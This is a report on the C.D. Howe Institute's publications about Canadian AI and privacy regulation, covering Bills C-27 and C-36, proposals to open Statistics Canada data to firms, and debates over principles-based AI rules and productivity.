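# The C.D. Howe Institute on AI Regulation and Productivity in Canada

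## The institute and Canada's attempts to legislate on AI

The C.D. Howe Institute is a Toronto think tank that publishes research on Canadian economic policy. It is a registered charity with no party affiliation, and most of its work concerns subjects such as taxes, monetary policy, trade and pensions. Since 2023 it has also published work on artificial intelligence, first on Bill C-27, a federal bill on privacy and AI, and later on how government should regulate AI, who should have access to data for training it, and whether it can lift Canada's weak productivity growth. The federal government has tried three times since 2020 to replace its private-sector privacy law. The second attempt, Bill C-27, would also have created a general law on AI. The first two bills died in Parliament, and the third was still awaiting its first debate in late summer 2026.

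### The institute, its money and its publications

The C.D. Howe Institute says it contributed to several large changes in Canadian policy, including freer trade in North America, inflation targeting and a stronger public pension system. Its list of research fields includes housing, energy and Canada's long-term competitiveness, but not AI. The institute files its AI work under economic headings. Wyonch's *From Hype to Output* (2026), its main study of AI and productivity, is listed both under innovation and business growth and under industry regulation and competition policy.

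Members and donors pay for most of the research. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that 31 percent of its 2025 income came from annual donations by academic, corporate and individual supporters, 25 percent from donations to its policy councils and working groups, 25 percent from endowments and research grants, 14 percent from events, and 3 percent from public-sector subscriptions. Charity Intelligence (2023), an outside evaluator of Canadian charities, put the institute's 2022 revenue at C$7.1 million, including C$6.0 million in donations. It recorded no government funding for the institute that year, after C$1.2 million in 2020 and C$0.9 million in 2021.

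Some of the institute's donors are large companies and the people who run them. The Corporate Mapping Project's *C.D Howe Institute*, a profile from a research project on corporate power in the fossil-fuel industry, names several for 2017, including Power Corporation of Canada, the energy company ATCO and Aaron Regent, the founder of Magris Resources, who gave $500,000. The institute refuses any gift that stipulates a result, and its conflict-of-interest policy requires disclosure in written work. These rules address attempts to buy a finding but do less about the gradual influence that can come from relying on companies as members. Because the institute breaks down its income by type and not by industry, the percentages don't show how much comes from firms with a stake in AI or data rules.

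How much to trust one of the institute's publications depends a good deal on its format. A Commentary is a full research paper, and an e-Brief is a shorter one. Internal staff, outside academics and independent experts review both, and external experts audit the review process every year. An Intelligence Memo is a short opinion piece on the institute's website, addressed to a policymaker or a wider group of readers. The institute's statement of its review policy lists books, Commentaries and e-Briefs, but not memos. A memo's claims rest on the author's standing and whatever evidence the author supplies.

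The institute takes no corporate positions on policy in any format and endorses no party or candidate. Each Commentary carries a notice that the views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect those of the members or the board. A headline is therefore inaccurate if it attributes an author's demand for an AI rule to the C.D. Howe Institute, which only judged the paper sound enough to publish.

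The institute's main authors on AI are Rosalie Wyonch, an associate director of research there; Daniel Schwanen, an economist who has served as its vice-president of research; and Anindya Sen, an economist at the University of Waterloo. In the 2026 Commentary, Wyonch thanks Schwanen, Sen and several anonymous referees for their comments.

### The productivity problem

Much of the institute's AI work stems from an older concern about Canada's slow productivity growth. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, largely determines how far living standards can rise over the long run. Using Statistics Canada data, Wyonch puts its average growth at about 3 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and at 1 percent between 2000 and 2019. Productivity then declined from mid-2020 to mid-2023 and has since grown at less than 1 percent a year. Output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent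 annual growth but takes about 70 years to double at 1 percent.

Mid-2020 is an awkward starting point for measuring the recent decline in productivity, because pandemic closures had just removed many low-wage service jobs from the average, which temporarily raised measured productivity. Some of the later fall was probably this effect reversing. This does not affect the evidence for the long slowdown, since the 1 percent figure stops in 2019.

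Wyonch adds that the productivity gap with the United States continues to widen. Growth has slowed in most rich countries since the 1970s, which could explain a slowdown in Canada but less easily explains a widening gap, because Canadian firms can buy much the same technology as American ones. Part of the cause seems to be how Canadian firms invest, compete or adopt new tools, although the aggregate figures cannot show which.

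AI has drawn interest as a way to raise productivity because firms in many industries could use it at low initial cost. Wyonch cautions that any gains may be slow to arrive. Electricity became a commercial technology in the 1880s but did not transform manufacturing until the 1920s, once owners had redesigned their factories around electric motors. She advises policymakers to concentrate on getting more businesses to use AI, including through clearer regulation and wider access to data. Unclear or badly drawn rules reduce output if they keep firms from using AI or the data it needs, while good rules may raise it if they make customers and managers more willing to rely on AI. Bill C-27 was the federal government's main attempt at such rules.

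### What Bill C-27 contained

Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament adopted in 2000. By the late 2010s, the federal Privacy Commissioner and a House of Commons committee were calling for reform. The government published a "Digital Charter" of ten principles in 2019, and in November 2020 it introduced Bill C-11, the first attempt to fully replace the privacy rules. The bill died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021.

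Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, kept the content of C-11 with changes and added an AI law. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a Library of Parliament guide for legislators, describes the bill's three acts. It also notes pressure from the European Union, which lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy law it considers adequate. Canada had held that status since 2001, and in 2022 it was due for reassessment under the EU's newer, stricter rules.

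Part 1 of the bill was the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), which would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules. It kept consent as the basis for collecting and using personal information, but added exceptions for certain business activities and for disclosures that serve socially beneficial purposes. Individuals would have gained the right to have their data erased and to receive an explanation of decisions that an automated system made about them. The act would also have set rules for de-identified data, which has been stripped of direct identifiers such as names but might still be identifiable when combined with other datasets. Although the CPPA was a privacy law, many of these provisions would have affected AI by governing what data developers could use and what companies had to explain when software made a decision. The institute first addressed AI regulation through the CPPA, in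 a 2023 paper on personal data.

The penalties were heavy by Canadian standards. The Privacy Commissioner could have recommended an administrative penalty of up to the greater of $10 million and 3 percent of an organization's gross global revenue. The percentage would have set the limit for any firm with revenue above about $333 million. For the most serious contraventions, and for obstructing the Commissioner, a court could have imposed a fine of up to the greater of $25 million and 5 percent of revenue.

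Part 2 would have created a Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. The Commissioner would have investigated, issued orders and recommended administrative penalties, but the tribunal would have decided whether to impose them.

Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA. It covered international and interprovincial trade and commerce in AI systems. Its main duties fell on whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" system, who would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output from the system's use. Harm meant physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. Biased output meant, roughly, output that disadvantaged people without justification on a ground that human rights law prohibits, such as race or sex.

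A company would first have had to assess whether its system was high-impact. If it was, the company would then have had to put the risk measures in place, monitor whether they worked, and keep records. It would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

When AIDA was introduced in 2022, it did not list high-impact systems and left the criteria for identifying them to later regulations. Companies could see what obligations high-impact systems would carry but could not tell whether their own systems qualified. This became one of the main complaints about the bill.

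The minister was responsible for enforcement and could designate an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to help. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it or offering it to others. The act also provided for administrative penalties, and for fines or prison sentences for offences. Charland and colleagues compare the design with the European Union's AI proposal of the time, which also set duties according to risk. The European text went further by banning some systems whose risk it treated as unacceptable.

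### From first reading to prorogation

François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced the bill on 16 June 2022, and it moved slowly. The House of Commons of Canada's *Commons Debates* (2023) show members resuming the second-reading debate on 7 March 2023, having last debated the bill on 28 November 2022. C-27 passed second reading, the stage at which members vote on a bill's principle, that April, and the House sent it to the industry committee for detailed study. While the committee was studying it in the autumn of 2023, Champagne proposed amendments that would have written classes of high-impact systems into AIDA, which partly met the complaint about the missing definition.

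The committee's study of Bill C-27 was still unfinished on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament at the request of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Prorogation ends a session, and government bills that have not passed by then die. *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026), by the law firm Gowling WLG, gives that date as the end of both the bill and the study. C-27 had been before Parliament for a little over two and a half years. Parliament never voted on the final text, so the bill's end is little evidence of whether members would have accepted AIDA. The government had put its privacy reform in the same bill, so that reform died too. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), writes that this left Canada without broad federal AI regulation and delayed its privacy reform for a second time.

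### The position in 2026

The next government handled the two subjects separately. In May 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, to the new post of minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. A national strategy called "AI for All" followed in 2026. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* reports that the strategy treats privacy protection as a core pillar, on the reasoning that responsible innovation and public trust depend on it. AIDA would have placed legal duties on companies, which a strategy does not do by itself.

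On 15 June 2026 Solomon introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. According to *Bill C-36* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, the bill keeps most of the CPPA, including many of the changes that the Commons committee had made to C-27. The maximum penalty also looks much the same, at $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026). But C-36 drops the tribunal and sets up a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. It also recognizes privacy as a fundamental right.

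C-36 does not include a replacement for AIDA. Gowling WLG notes that the bill contains rules on automated decisions but no separate AI statute. It would therefore place new duties on companies that use AI on personal data, but would mostly not cover systems that handle no personal data, such as those that control industrial machinery. AIDA would have covered such systems if they met its high-impact criteria.

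The bill's progress has been slow too. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed it at second reading in late July 2026, with no debate yet held, and the entry was unchanged in late August. Parliament returned in September. By late October Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who follows these bills closely, was listing privacy reform and AI regulation among the digital issues under debate there, in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280* (Geist, 2026). PIPEDA was still in force on 23 November, when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026) described it as the country's federal private-sector privacy law. The House of Commons of Canada's *Order Paper and Notice Paper No. 180* (2026), for the sitting of 7 December, belongs to the session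 in which Solomon introduced C-36, so the bill has not died with the end of a session, as C-27 did.

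## Personal data: the 2023 paper on Bill C-27 and the 2026 proposal to open public datasets

The institute published an e-Brief on Bill C-27's privacy rules in November 2023, while the Commons industry committee was still studying the bill. In that e-Brief, *Getting Personal*, Schwanen (2023) supported the CPPA and the tribunal that would have come with it, and advised legislators against making the rules stricter. In a February 2026 Commentary on the supply of data, Anindya Sen proposes letting companies train AI on some of the confidential records that Statistics Canada holds about Canadians. Both economists have to judge how much privacy risk to accept for the sake of growth.

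### Why Schwanen backed the CPPA

Schwanen starts from the economic value of privacy. Patients share health information more readily when they trust the recipient to keep it confidential, and firms compete partly on how they treat customers' data. That competition works badly when customers can't tell what they are giving away. A phone may record its owner's movements without the owner noticing, and few people have time to read consent forms. Schwanen accepts that this lack of information justifies regulation.

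Schwanen draws on Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar who uses the term "privacy self-management" for laws that leave each person to weigh the costs and benefits of sharing data. Solove thinks this is too much to expect of people, because harm often comes from many small disclosures that different organizations combine over time. But he rejects rules that take the choice away, and prefers common safety standards like those for food and cars. Schwanen judges that the CPPA broadly follows this advice. The CPPA would have required plainer requests for consent while letting companies use de-identified data for internal research without asking again.

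### Three objections to a stricter law

A month before the e-Brief, Champagne had proposed amendments that would call privacy a "fundamental right" in the bill's preamble and purpose clause. The Privacy Commissioner had recommended this change earlier in 2023. Schwanen objects that the bill does not define privacy, so the Commissioner, or a government writing regulations, could read the right broadly and restrict useful data without considering what society loses. Schwanen reports that the previous Commissioner, during the debate on C-11, considered many private uses of data desirable but held that they must yield to privacy rights when the two conflict.

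Schwanen writes that Canadian courts already treat privacy as a quasi-constitutional right, and that it is unclear what the new wording would achieve. This weakens his objection, since wording that has little effect should also do little damage. Its effect would probably come in close cases, where it could lead a regulator to favour the individual.

Schwanen's second concern is cost. He expects the new duties on disclosure, data protection and reporting to make business more expensive. He notes that C-11 had already drawn warnings about barriers to entry for smaller firms. He wants Parliament to pause there, see what the law costs in practice, and correct any weakness at the five-year review. He gives no estimate of the cost, which makes it hard to compare with the benefit of stronger protection.

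Citizen Lab, a technology and human rights research group at the University of Toronto, wanted much stronger protection. According to Tech Newsday's *Proposed privacy law lets personal data be 'exploited' by Canadian firms* (2022), the group proposed 19 changes to the bill's wording, though Christopher Parsons, who co-wrote the proposals, thought it would be best to withdraw the bill and start again. Citizen Lab wanted companies that relied on their own "legitimate interest" to tell people and let them opt out. Kate Robertson, a researcher there, asked the Commons committee for a wider definition of de-identified data and narrower exceptions to consent. Such changes would add to firms' costs, as Schwanen fears. But a company with ten employees can hold records on a million people, so the risk to individuals depends more on the data than on the size of the firm.

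Much of this dispute is about how safe de-identified data is. Citizen Lab wanted to abolish the bill's distinction between de-identified data and anonymous data, which the CPPA would not have regulated at all. Lisa Austin and David Lie had criticized a similar distinction in C-11. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Bill C-11 and exceptions to consent for de-identified personal information*, they argue that research has found no sharp boundary between identifiable and non-identifiable data, only ways of reducing the risk of re-identification. Schwanen concedes that some risk remains but doubts that a reasonable person would want further limits because of it, given the bill's other rules against misuse.

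The remaining objection concerns the provinces. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own private-sector privacy laws, so a firm that operates across Canada must keep several policies or apply the strictest one everywhere. It might also leave a small province whose rules cost too much to follow. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was among the critics who saw the provinces as an opportunity. As Schwanen describes their view, constitutional limits had kept the federal bill from going further, because Ottawa had to base it on its power over trade and commerce. If Parliament passed the bill with few amendments, these critics could seek stronger rights province by province.

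A patchwork of laws is costly, but a uniform law could be strict or lenient. Provinces could end the patchwork by copying the most protective law among them as easily as by copying a weaker federal one. Schwanen accepts that some provincial experimentation could help find the right balance, as long as the rules eventually converge.

### What Schwanen recommended

Schwanen recommends four measures to make the law easier to understand and cheaper to follow. A joint body of government and business would run a public education campaign, so that people could notice when a company's policy departed from the norm. Ottawa would use its trade and commerce power to seek harmonized provincial laws, or at least mutual recognition. Small firms that handle no sensitive information would get more time to comply and standard templates for their policies and reports. An advisory Privacy Council of regulators,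 consumers, businesses and researchers would review how well the law worked and help set up regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision and adjusted rules.

The relief for small firms is the best targeted of these proposals because it depends on the sensitivity of the data as well as the size of the company. The education campaign fits less well with the rest of the e-Brief. If Solove is right that even well-informed people cannot follow how dozens of organizations combine their data, better information will be of limited help.

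News coverage mostly relayed the recommendations. Tech Newsday's *Ottawa and provinces should harmonize privacy laws, says think tank* (2023) led with harmonization, and Insurance Portal, a trade publication, summarized the e-Brief without criticism. In the C.D. Howe Institute's press release for the paper, *Ottawa should beware pitfalls in new rules addressing privacy* (2023), Schwanen called the critics' approach "more paternalistic". That describes some of their demands poorly, since Citizen Lab's proposed right to opt out would have given individuals an extra choice.

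### Sen's proposal for Statistics Canada data

C-27 would mostly have governed data that companies already held or could collect. A startup with few customers holds little data and can collect little more. Sen (2026), in *The Missing Pillar of Canada's AI Strategy*, argues that Ottawa has funded talent, research and computing but neglected this shortage. Data is also nonrival, meaning that one firm's use of a dataset doesn't reduce what is available to others, so the economic case for sharing it is strong.

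Sen's main examples are datasets that no company could assemble alone. The Longitudinal Administrative Databank follows a fifth of Canadian tax filers from 1982 onward and records their incomes, family circumstances and immigration history. The National Ambulatory Care Reporting System holds millions of records of emergency and outpatient visits. A model trained on these records could learn how waiting times affect the risk of death or deterioration, and help hospitals decide whom to treat first. Sen also lists commercial uses such as credit scoring, fraud detection and customer segmentation. Because these datasets cover nearly the whole population, models trained on them should be less affected by gaps in the data than models trained on what a single online platform collects.

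Access is currently slow. Researchers must justify their request, pass a criminal record check and work on the computers at a university's research data centre. Staff inspect any results before releasing them. Sen would build on this process by opening it to companies through a national pilot, perhaps only to firms subject to Canadian privacy law. A committee would judge each application by the firm's likely commercial success and its effect on Canadian innovation. Those are odd measures of social benefit, since a lender could profit from a better credit model that leaves the people it rejects worse off.

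### Re-identification and the tools against it

Removing names from a dataset often fails to hide the people in it. Re-identification usually involves finding an unusual combination of details in the dataset and matching it to the same combination in a source that includes names. In 2006 Netflix published more than 100 million film ratings without subscribers' names. Narayanan and Shmatikov, whose 2008 study Sen cites, identified some of the subscribers by matching their ratings with signed reviews on the film website IMDb. The Australian government later put the billing records of about 2.9 million patients online. Culnane and colleagues (2017) identified professional athletes among them by comparing treatment dates with news of injuries and surgery.

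These cases bear on Schwanen's question about the reasonable person. In both, the publisher believed the data was safe, but the information needed to defeat the protection was already public. The cases don't show how often this happens or how many people in a typical dataset are exposed. Both datasets were open to anyone, and a similar attack would be much harder under Statistics Canada's controlled access.

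Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. The publisher adds random noise to each answer. Formally, a method M meets the standard with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. Suppose an agency publishes the number of people of one religion in a neighbourhood, with ε set at 0.5. The standard method changes the count by an average of 2, which obscures a count of 3 but hardly affects a count of 30,000. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census, and Statistics Canada is studying it. Sen acknowledges that the noise could make the data less useful for training models, especially where firms need fine detail.

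Federated learning trains a model where the data is held, so the data doesn't have to be moved. A company could ask Statistics Canada to train a model on confidential records together with the company's own data. The company would get back only the weights, the numbers the model has learned. Because a trained model can retain traces of individual records, the agency would still have to check the weights before releasing them. Ontario already has a simpler arrangement of this kind. Since 2016, staff at ICES, a health research institute, have run approved analyses for private-sector researchers, who typically don't receive the patient records.

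Synthetic data consists of artificial records that reproduce the statistical patterns of real ones. Developers have used it to train models that predict disease, and Sen wants public money to produce more of it. As with differential privacy, there is a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Records that follow the originals too closely may reveal details about people with unusual records, while looser ones may lose the rare cases that are most important for training a medical model.

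Sen uses "sandbox" for two things. The first is a secure computing environment where firms can analyse data but not remove it, which protects privacy directly. The second follows Britain's planned AI Growth Lab, where companies would test products on real users under government supervision. Sen would link these test sandboxes to universities and to regional strengths, such as fisheries in Nova Scotia and mining in Saskatchewan. The tests could show whether a product works or causes harm, but they would not by themselves prevent re-identification.

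### The cost-benefit model

Sen wants privacy law to include a social-benefit test, and offers a model that he and colleagues first developed for health data. A custodian, such as a hospital, chooses how much data, d, to release. The benefit to society, B, rises with d but levels off as additional data stops adding new information. The custodian pays a cost, C, to store, protect and supply the data. Individuals bear an expected harm, H, which combines the chance of a privacy breach with its severity and rises at an increasing rate with d. The best choice of d maximizes B − C − H, which happens when the benefit of one more unit of data equals the cost and harm it adds.

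Sen draws the curves without numbers, so these figures are only illustrative. Let the benefit of releasing d units of data be 20d − d², the custodian's cost 4d and the harm d². A custodian who ignores harm maximizes 16d − d² and releases 8 units, while one who counts it maximizes 16d − 2d² and releases 4.

| Data released | Benefit | Custodian's cost | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
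| 4 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 96 | 32 | 64 | 0 |

Ignoring harm and refusing every request both waste the entire gain from opening data. Sen's evidence from health care points mostly to refusal as the problem. Data custodians there may be liable for a breach and receive none of the benefit from research, so they have good reason to refuse. A formal test could give them a defensible reason to approve requests.

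The weakest part of the test is its estimate of harm. Suppose the custodian assumes a harm of d² and releases 4 units, but the true harm is 3d². The harm is then 48, and the net benefit falls from 32 to zero. The best choice would have been 2 units, for a net benefit of 16. Real custodians could easily be wrong by that much, because the chance of re-identification depends on what other datasets exist, including ones that nobody has published yet. The test is also limited because, as Sen notes, the right amount of data depends on the type and purpose of the algorithm.

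Privacy-enhancing tools would reduce the harm from releasing data, which would justify releasing more of it. They would also reduce the benefit if they made the data less accurate, so the test has to include both effects.

### Public trust and demand from firms

Canadians have objected to this kind of data use before. Sen recalls the reaction in 2018, when Statistics Canada asked the credit agency TransUnion for people's financial records without their consent. Another outcry followed in 2022 over the Public Health Agency's use of location data from TELUS phones to study the spread of COVID-19. The TELUS data was de-identified and aggregated, and Sen thinks much of the coverage was inaccurate. He argues that a transparent cost-benefit framework would have calmed many concerns.

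Citizen Lab drew a different lesson from the TELUS case. It thought the data collection was probably legal but that Ottawa had failed to ensure meaningful consent, and it worried that a later government could use similar data to study visits to family health centres. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Revamp of federal privacy law fails to fix deficiencies in current legislation*, Citizen Lab also complained that C-27 did not specify which uses counted as socially beneficial. Scassa had raised a related concern about C-11. In parliamentary testimony republished on openparliament.ca, she called for transparency about how organizations use such data and suggested a governance framework to limit that use.

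A published social-benefit test would partly answer these complaints, but it would not supply consent, which matters more when the recipient is a company. Sen writes that Canadians share information with Statistics Canada because they trust it and see a benefit to society. That is less true of tax records, which people have to file. Some taxpayers who accept the use of their records in public research would object to a lender using them to train a credit model. If the pilot damaged trust in Statistics Canada, people might answer its surveys less honestly, which would reduce the quality and value of its data.

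It is also unclear how many firms want the data. Private-sector researchers can already use Statistics Canada microdata for a fee, but Sen "could not find strong evidence" that organizations outside government do so, or any documentation of why they don't. He suspects that the slow approval process puts them off, but the data may instead be unsuited to their products, since Statistics Canada collects nothing in real time. The first explanation supports easier access, but if the second is right, even a well-designed pilot would attract few users. A small pilot could help show which explanation is right if the agency recorded who applied, who dropped out and why.

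Sen also sees a chance for Canada to get ahead of Europe, where he finds no comparable access for private firms. In the same Commentary, he describes the European Health Data Space, which will let companies apply to use health data, so any lead might be short.

The idea of sharing more data with private firms predates Sen's proposal. François Joli-Coeur, a witness at a committee hearing on C-27 recorded on openparliament.ca, noted that others on the panel had suggested letting private organizations receive data for socially beneficial purposes. The institute promoted Sen's version in a 2026 press release, *Data Supply Chains Are a Missing Link in Canada's AI Strategy*, which sets out his main recommendations. The release left out his finding about the access firms already have, which readers would need to judge the pilot.

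### The two papers and Bill C-36

Four months after Sen's Commentary, Solomon introduced Bill C-36. The table compares the main recommendations with the first-reading text of the bill.

| Recommendation | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|
| Public education (Schwanen) | The new regulator may run information programs; no joint body with business |
| Harmonization (Schwanen) | The regulator may consult provincial counterparts and make agreements with them |
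| Lighter rules for small firms (Schwanen) | The regulator must consider a firm's size and revenue; no section specifically for small firms |
| Privacy Council (Schwanen) | None |
| Social-benefit test (Sen) | None; a narrower test weighs a firm's interest against harm to the individual |
| Sandboxes (both) | None |
| Pilot access to Statistics Canada data (Sen) | Outside the bill, which does not cover federal institutions under the Privacy Act |

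The partial matches are not evidence that either paper influenced the government. PIPEDA already provides for public education and consultation with the provinces, so a new privacy law would probably have included both anyway.

Bill C-36 adopts the "fundamental right" wording that Schwanen opposed, whereas C-27 originally had only a "right of privacy", as Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes. But the same clause also recognizes organizations' need to use personal information, and the regulator must consider economic growth, competition and innovation. Privacy therefore seems unlikely to override every other interest in the way Schwanen feared.

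The bill has no tribunal, so it lacks the check on the Privacy Commissioner that he welcomed. But Gowling WLG notes that the Commissioner's authority over the private sector would pass to a commissioner within the new regulator. In *Fix Bill C-36*, the campaign group OpenMedia welcomes the fundamental right but objects that Cabinet would appoint the new body and that it would report to the AI minister, whose job includes promoting the industry.

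C-36's rules on data for AI development are mixed from Sen's point of view. A company could still use de-identified data for its own research without consent, which mainly helps companies that already have plenty of data. It could also re-identify people to test whether a model built on such data was fair and accurate. The standard for anonymous data is looser than in C-27. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, C-27 required that no individual could be identified, whereas C-36 requires that there be no reasonably foreseeable risk of identification. Data that meets the new standard falls outside the law, so firms could share more of it freely. The cases Sen cites suggest some caution, because in each one the publisher failed to foresee the risk.

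C-36 has no section corresponding to C-27's exception for socially beneficial purposes, the provision closest to what Sen wants to expand. It does widen the "legitimate interest" exception to cover disclosing data as well as collecting and using it. A firm would first have to assess the effect on privacy and show that its interest outweighed any foreseeable harm to the individual. It could not use the exception to influence people's behaviour or decisions. Sen's test would also weigh harm against a gain, but the gain would be the benefit to society rather than the firm's own interest.

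Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites Michael Geist's estimate that the law would take effect in about 2030. A pilot of the kind Sen proposes might not have to wait for the law, because Statistics Canada already admits private-sector researchers for a fee.

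## How to regulate AI: from AIDA to the memos of 2025 and 2026

The C.D. Howe Institute published very little about AIDA while Parliament was considering it. Schwanen's 2023 e-Brief on Bill C-27 dealt with the privacy rules and mentioned AIDA only in a footnote. The institute does not appear to have ever published a full study of the act. It began writing about AI regulation in earnest only in December 2025, eleven months after prorogation ended the bill, and mostly in Intelligence Memos.

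The closest the institute came to commenting on AIDA at the time was a memo by Napas Thein, a master's student in public policy who was first runner-up in its memo competition for graduate students in October 2023. Thein (2023), in *Canada Needs its Own AI Regulatory Framework*, urged Champagne to build on Ottawa's ethical frameworks for AI with guidance "and possibly legislation", and to plan for job losses. The other three recommendations were meant to get people to use AI, through lessons in high schools, free temporary access to approved tools for small businesses and nonprofits, and grants for training. AIDA had been before Parliament for 16 months by then, but Thein mentions it only once, as a plan, and doesn't discuss its contents.

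### Schwanen's case against precaution

Schwanen made his argument in a Financial Post op-ed, *Canada's AI strategy needs to avoid excessive precaution* (2025), and eight days later in a nearly identical memo, *The Timidity Danger in AI Regulation* (2025). He starts from economic growth. Canada has paid for AI research and talent, but he expects both to move to wherever people can make the most of them, so companies need room to develop and sell products at home. He thinks regulators should prevent clearly defined harms to privacy, reputation, competition and security, but that AI changes too quickly for them to know in advance who will cause those harms or how. He concludes that the rules should state principles, as Canada's banking regulation does, and leave firms free to experiment.

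In *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Reshaping Canada's Economy. Policy Must Catch Up*, Schwanen and Wyonch (2026) recommend legislation that applies equally to every technology and firm. They would update existing law on consumer protection, competition, human rights and liability rather than create a new regime that overlaps with it. They also fear that investment will leave if Canada's rules are much stricter than those of its trading partners.

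Existing law covers many uses of AI. The law firm Osler points out in *Finding the balance* that human rights legislation prohibits discrimination when AI systems are involved in a decision, and that employment law also applies. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored the application, let alone why the score was low. AIDA would have required the companies responsible for high-impact systems to look for bias and keep records before anyone complained.

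The speed of change is a good reason not to write particular designs into a statute. It is a weaker reason to rely on existing law, because a government that can't predict new harms can't be sure that its current statutes cover them. AIDA was also less prescriptive than the kind of rule Schwanen criticizes, since it left much of the method to companies and applied its main duties to high-impact systems. Schwanen and Wyonch likewise want oversight to concentrate on plausible and material harms. Neither memo mentions AIDA, but both differ little from it on these points. The main difference is whether companies should have a legal duty to search for risks before anyone is hurt, and whether that duty needs its own statute and enforcer.

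Schwanen and Wyonch concede that AI systems can be opaque or biased, that errors in credit, hiring and health care have real consequences, and that too little regulation could erode confidence in markets and institutions. They regard trust as a limit on how far AI spreads, so by their own reasoning some regulation could increase its use. In his December memo, Schwanen also calls for new tools against deepfakes and price-fixing by AI, and for regulators to track which users of AI have the capacity to do harm. That last request is a lot to ask, because someone would have to collect information from companies that had broken no law, and human rights or consumer protection law is poorly suited to that.

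### Price-fixing without an agreement

Price-fixing is a useful test of technology-neutral law. In Canada, the criminal offence requires an agreement between competitors. Suppose two retailers each use software to set prices, and each program learns that undercutting the other leads to a price war. The programs might settle on high prices even though nobody at either company has agreed to anything. Customers would pay about what they would under a cartel, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove the offence.

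In his April 2026 Commentary on competition law, *Chipping In*, Schwanen accepts that AI could collude on prices without human intervention. He sets the matter aside on the grounds that competition authorities know of the danger and have built up their capacity to deal with it. Singh (2024) gives evidence of that awareness in *Competition Commissioner*, reporting that submissions to the Competition Bureau, Canada's competition authority, had raised both algorithmic collusion and deepfakes. However, the authorities can act on collusion by AI only if a law applies to it.

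Recent amendments described in the same Commentary may offer an answer. They let the Bureau seek remedies against companies whose actions, alone or together, substantially lessen competition, without necessarily proving a specific anti-competitive act. They seem to fit the two retailers better than the criminal offence does, and they are the sort of update to existing law that Schwanen and Wyonch recommend.

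But Schwanen is uneasy about how the Bureau will use its new powers. He finds its October 2025 enforcement guidelines broad and imprecise, and wants it to spell out which effects it is trying to prevent. Principles-based rules adapt well to new technology, but firms often can't tell what they require until the regulator fills in the details. Companies had complained about AIDA's undefined "high-impact" systems for the same reason.

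### How far the comparison with banking holds

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), already has a guideline of the kind Schwanen has in mind. Guideline E-23 covers the risk that a model, such as one that scores loan applicants, leads to bad decisions because of its design or use. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline applies to every type of model, from traditional actuarial methods to AI, and prohibits no particular technique. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall explains that it sets three outcomes, supported by twelve principles: institutions must understand and manage model risk across the enterprise, match their controls to the risk, and govern each model throughout its life.

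So regulators can write principles-based rules for AI, but E-23 takes effect only in May 2027, and nobody can yet say how well it works. OSFI has also begun adding detail, issuing a bulletin on generative and agentic AI in July 2026. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, the bulletin gives institutions practical guidance on cybersecurity, resilience and outside suppliers.

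The comparison with banking is weakest on supervision. A bank needs permission to operate and answers to a standing supervisor. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Fit for Purpose* describes OSFI as led by a single Superintendent with sole responsibility for prudential regulation and supervision. If a bank interprets a principle too loosely, OSFI can question its managers, examine its records and demand changes before customers lose money. Most AI developers need no licence and have no equivalent supervisor. Without one, a principle is in effect advice until someone sues or a regulator opens a case.

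Schwanen doesn't say who would supervise AI as OSFI supervises banks. The existing regulators he and Wyonch rely on could fill some of this role, but they mostly investigate particular conduct rather than supervise firms continuously. AIDA's proposed AI and Data Commissioner would have come closer to OSFI's role, but with fewer powers than a bank supervisor. Copying the whole banking model would therefore mean heavier regulation than AIDA, which would not have required a licence.

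Banking regulation also includes specific rules, such as numerical minimums for capital. *The Era of Digital Financial Innovation* (2020), an earlier institute paper on the history of financial innovation, proposed a fairly specific rule for AI in lending. According to Investment Executive's *Don't sleep on the risks of innovation*, its author, former Bank of Canada deputy governor David Longworth, recommended that regulators require "explainable AI", meaning techniques that let people oversee how a system reaches its decisions. Unlike E-23, that requirement would rule out some models.

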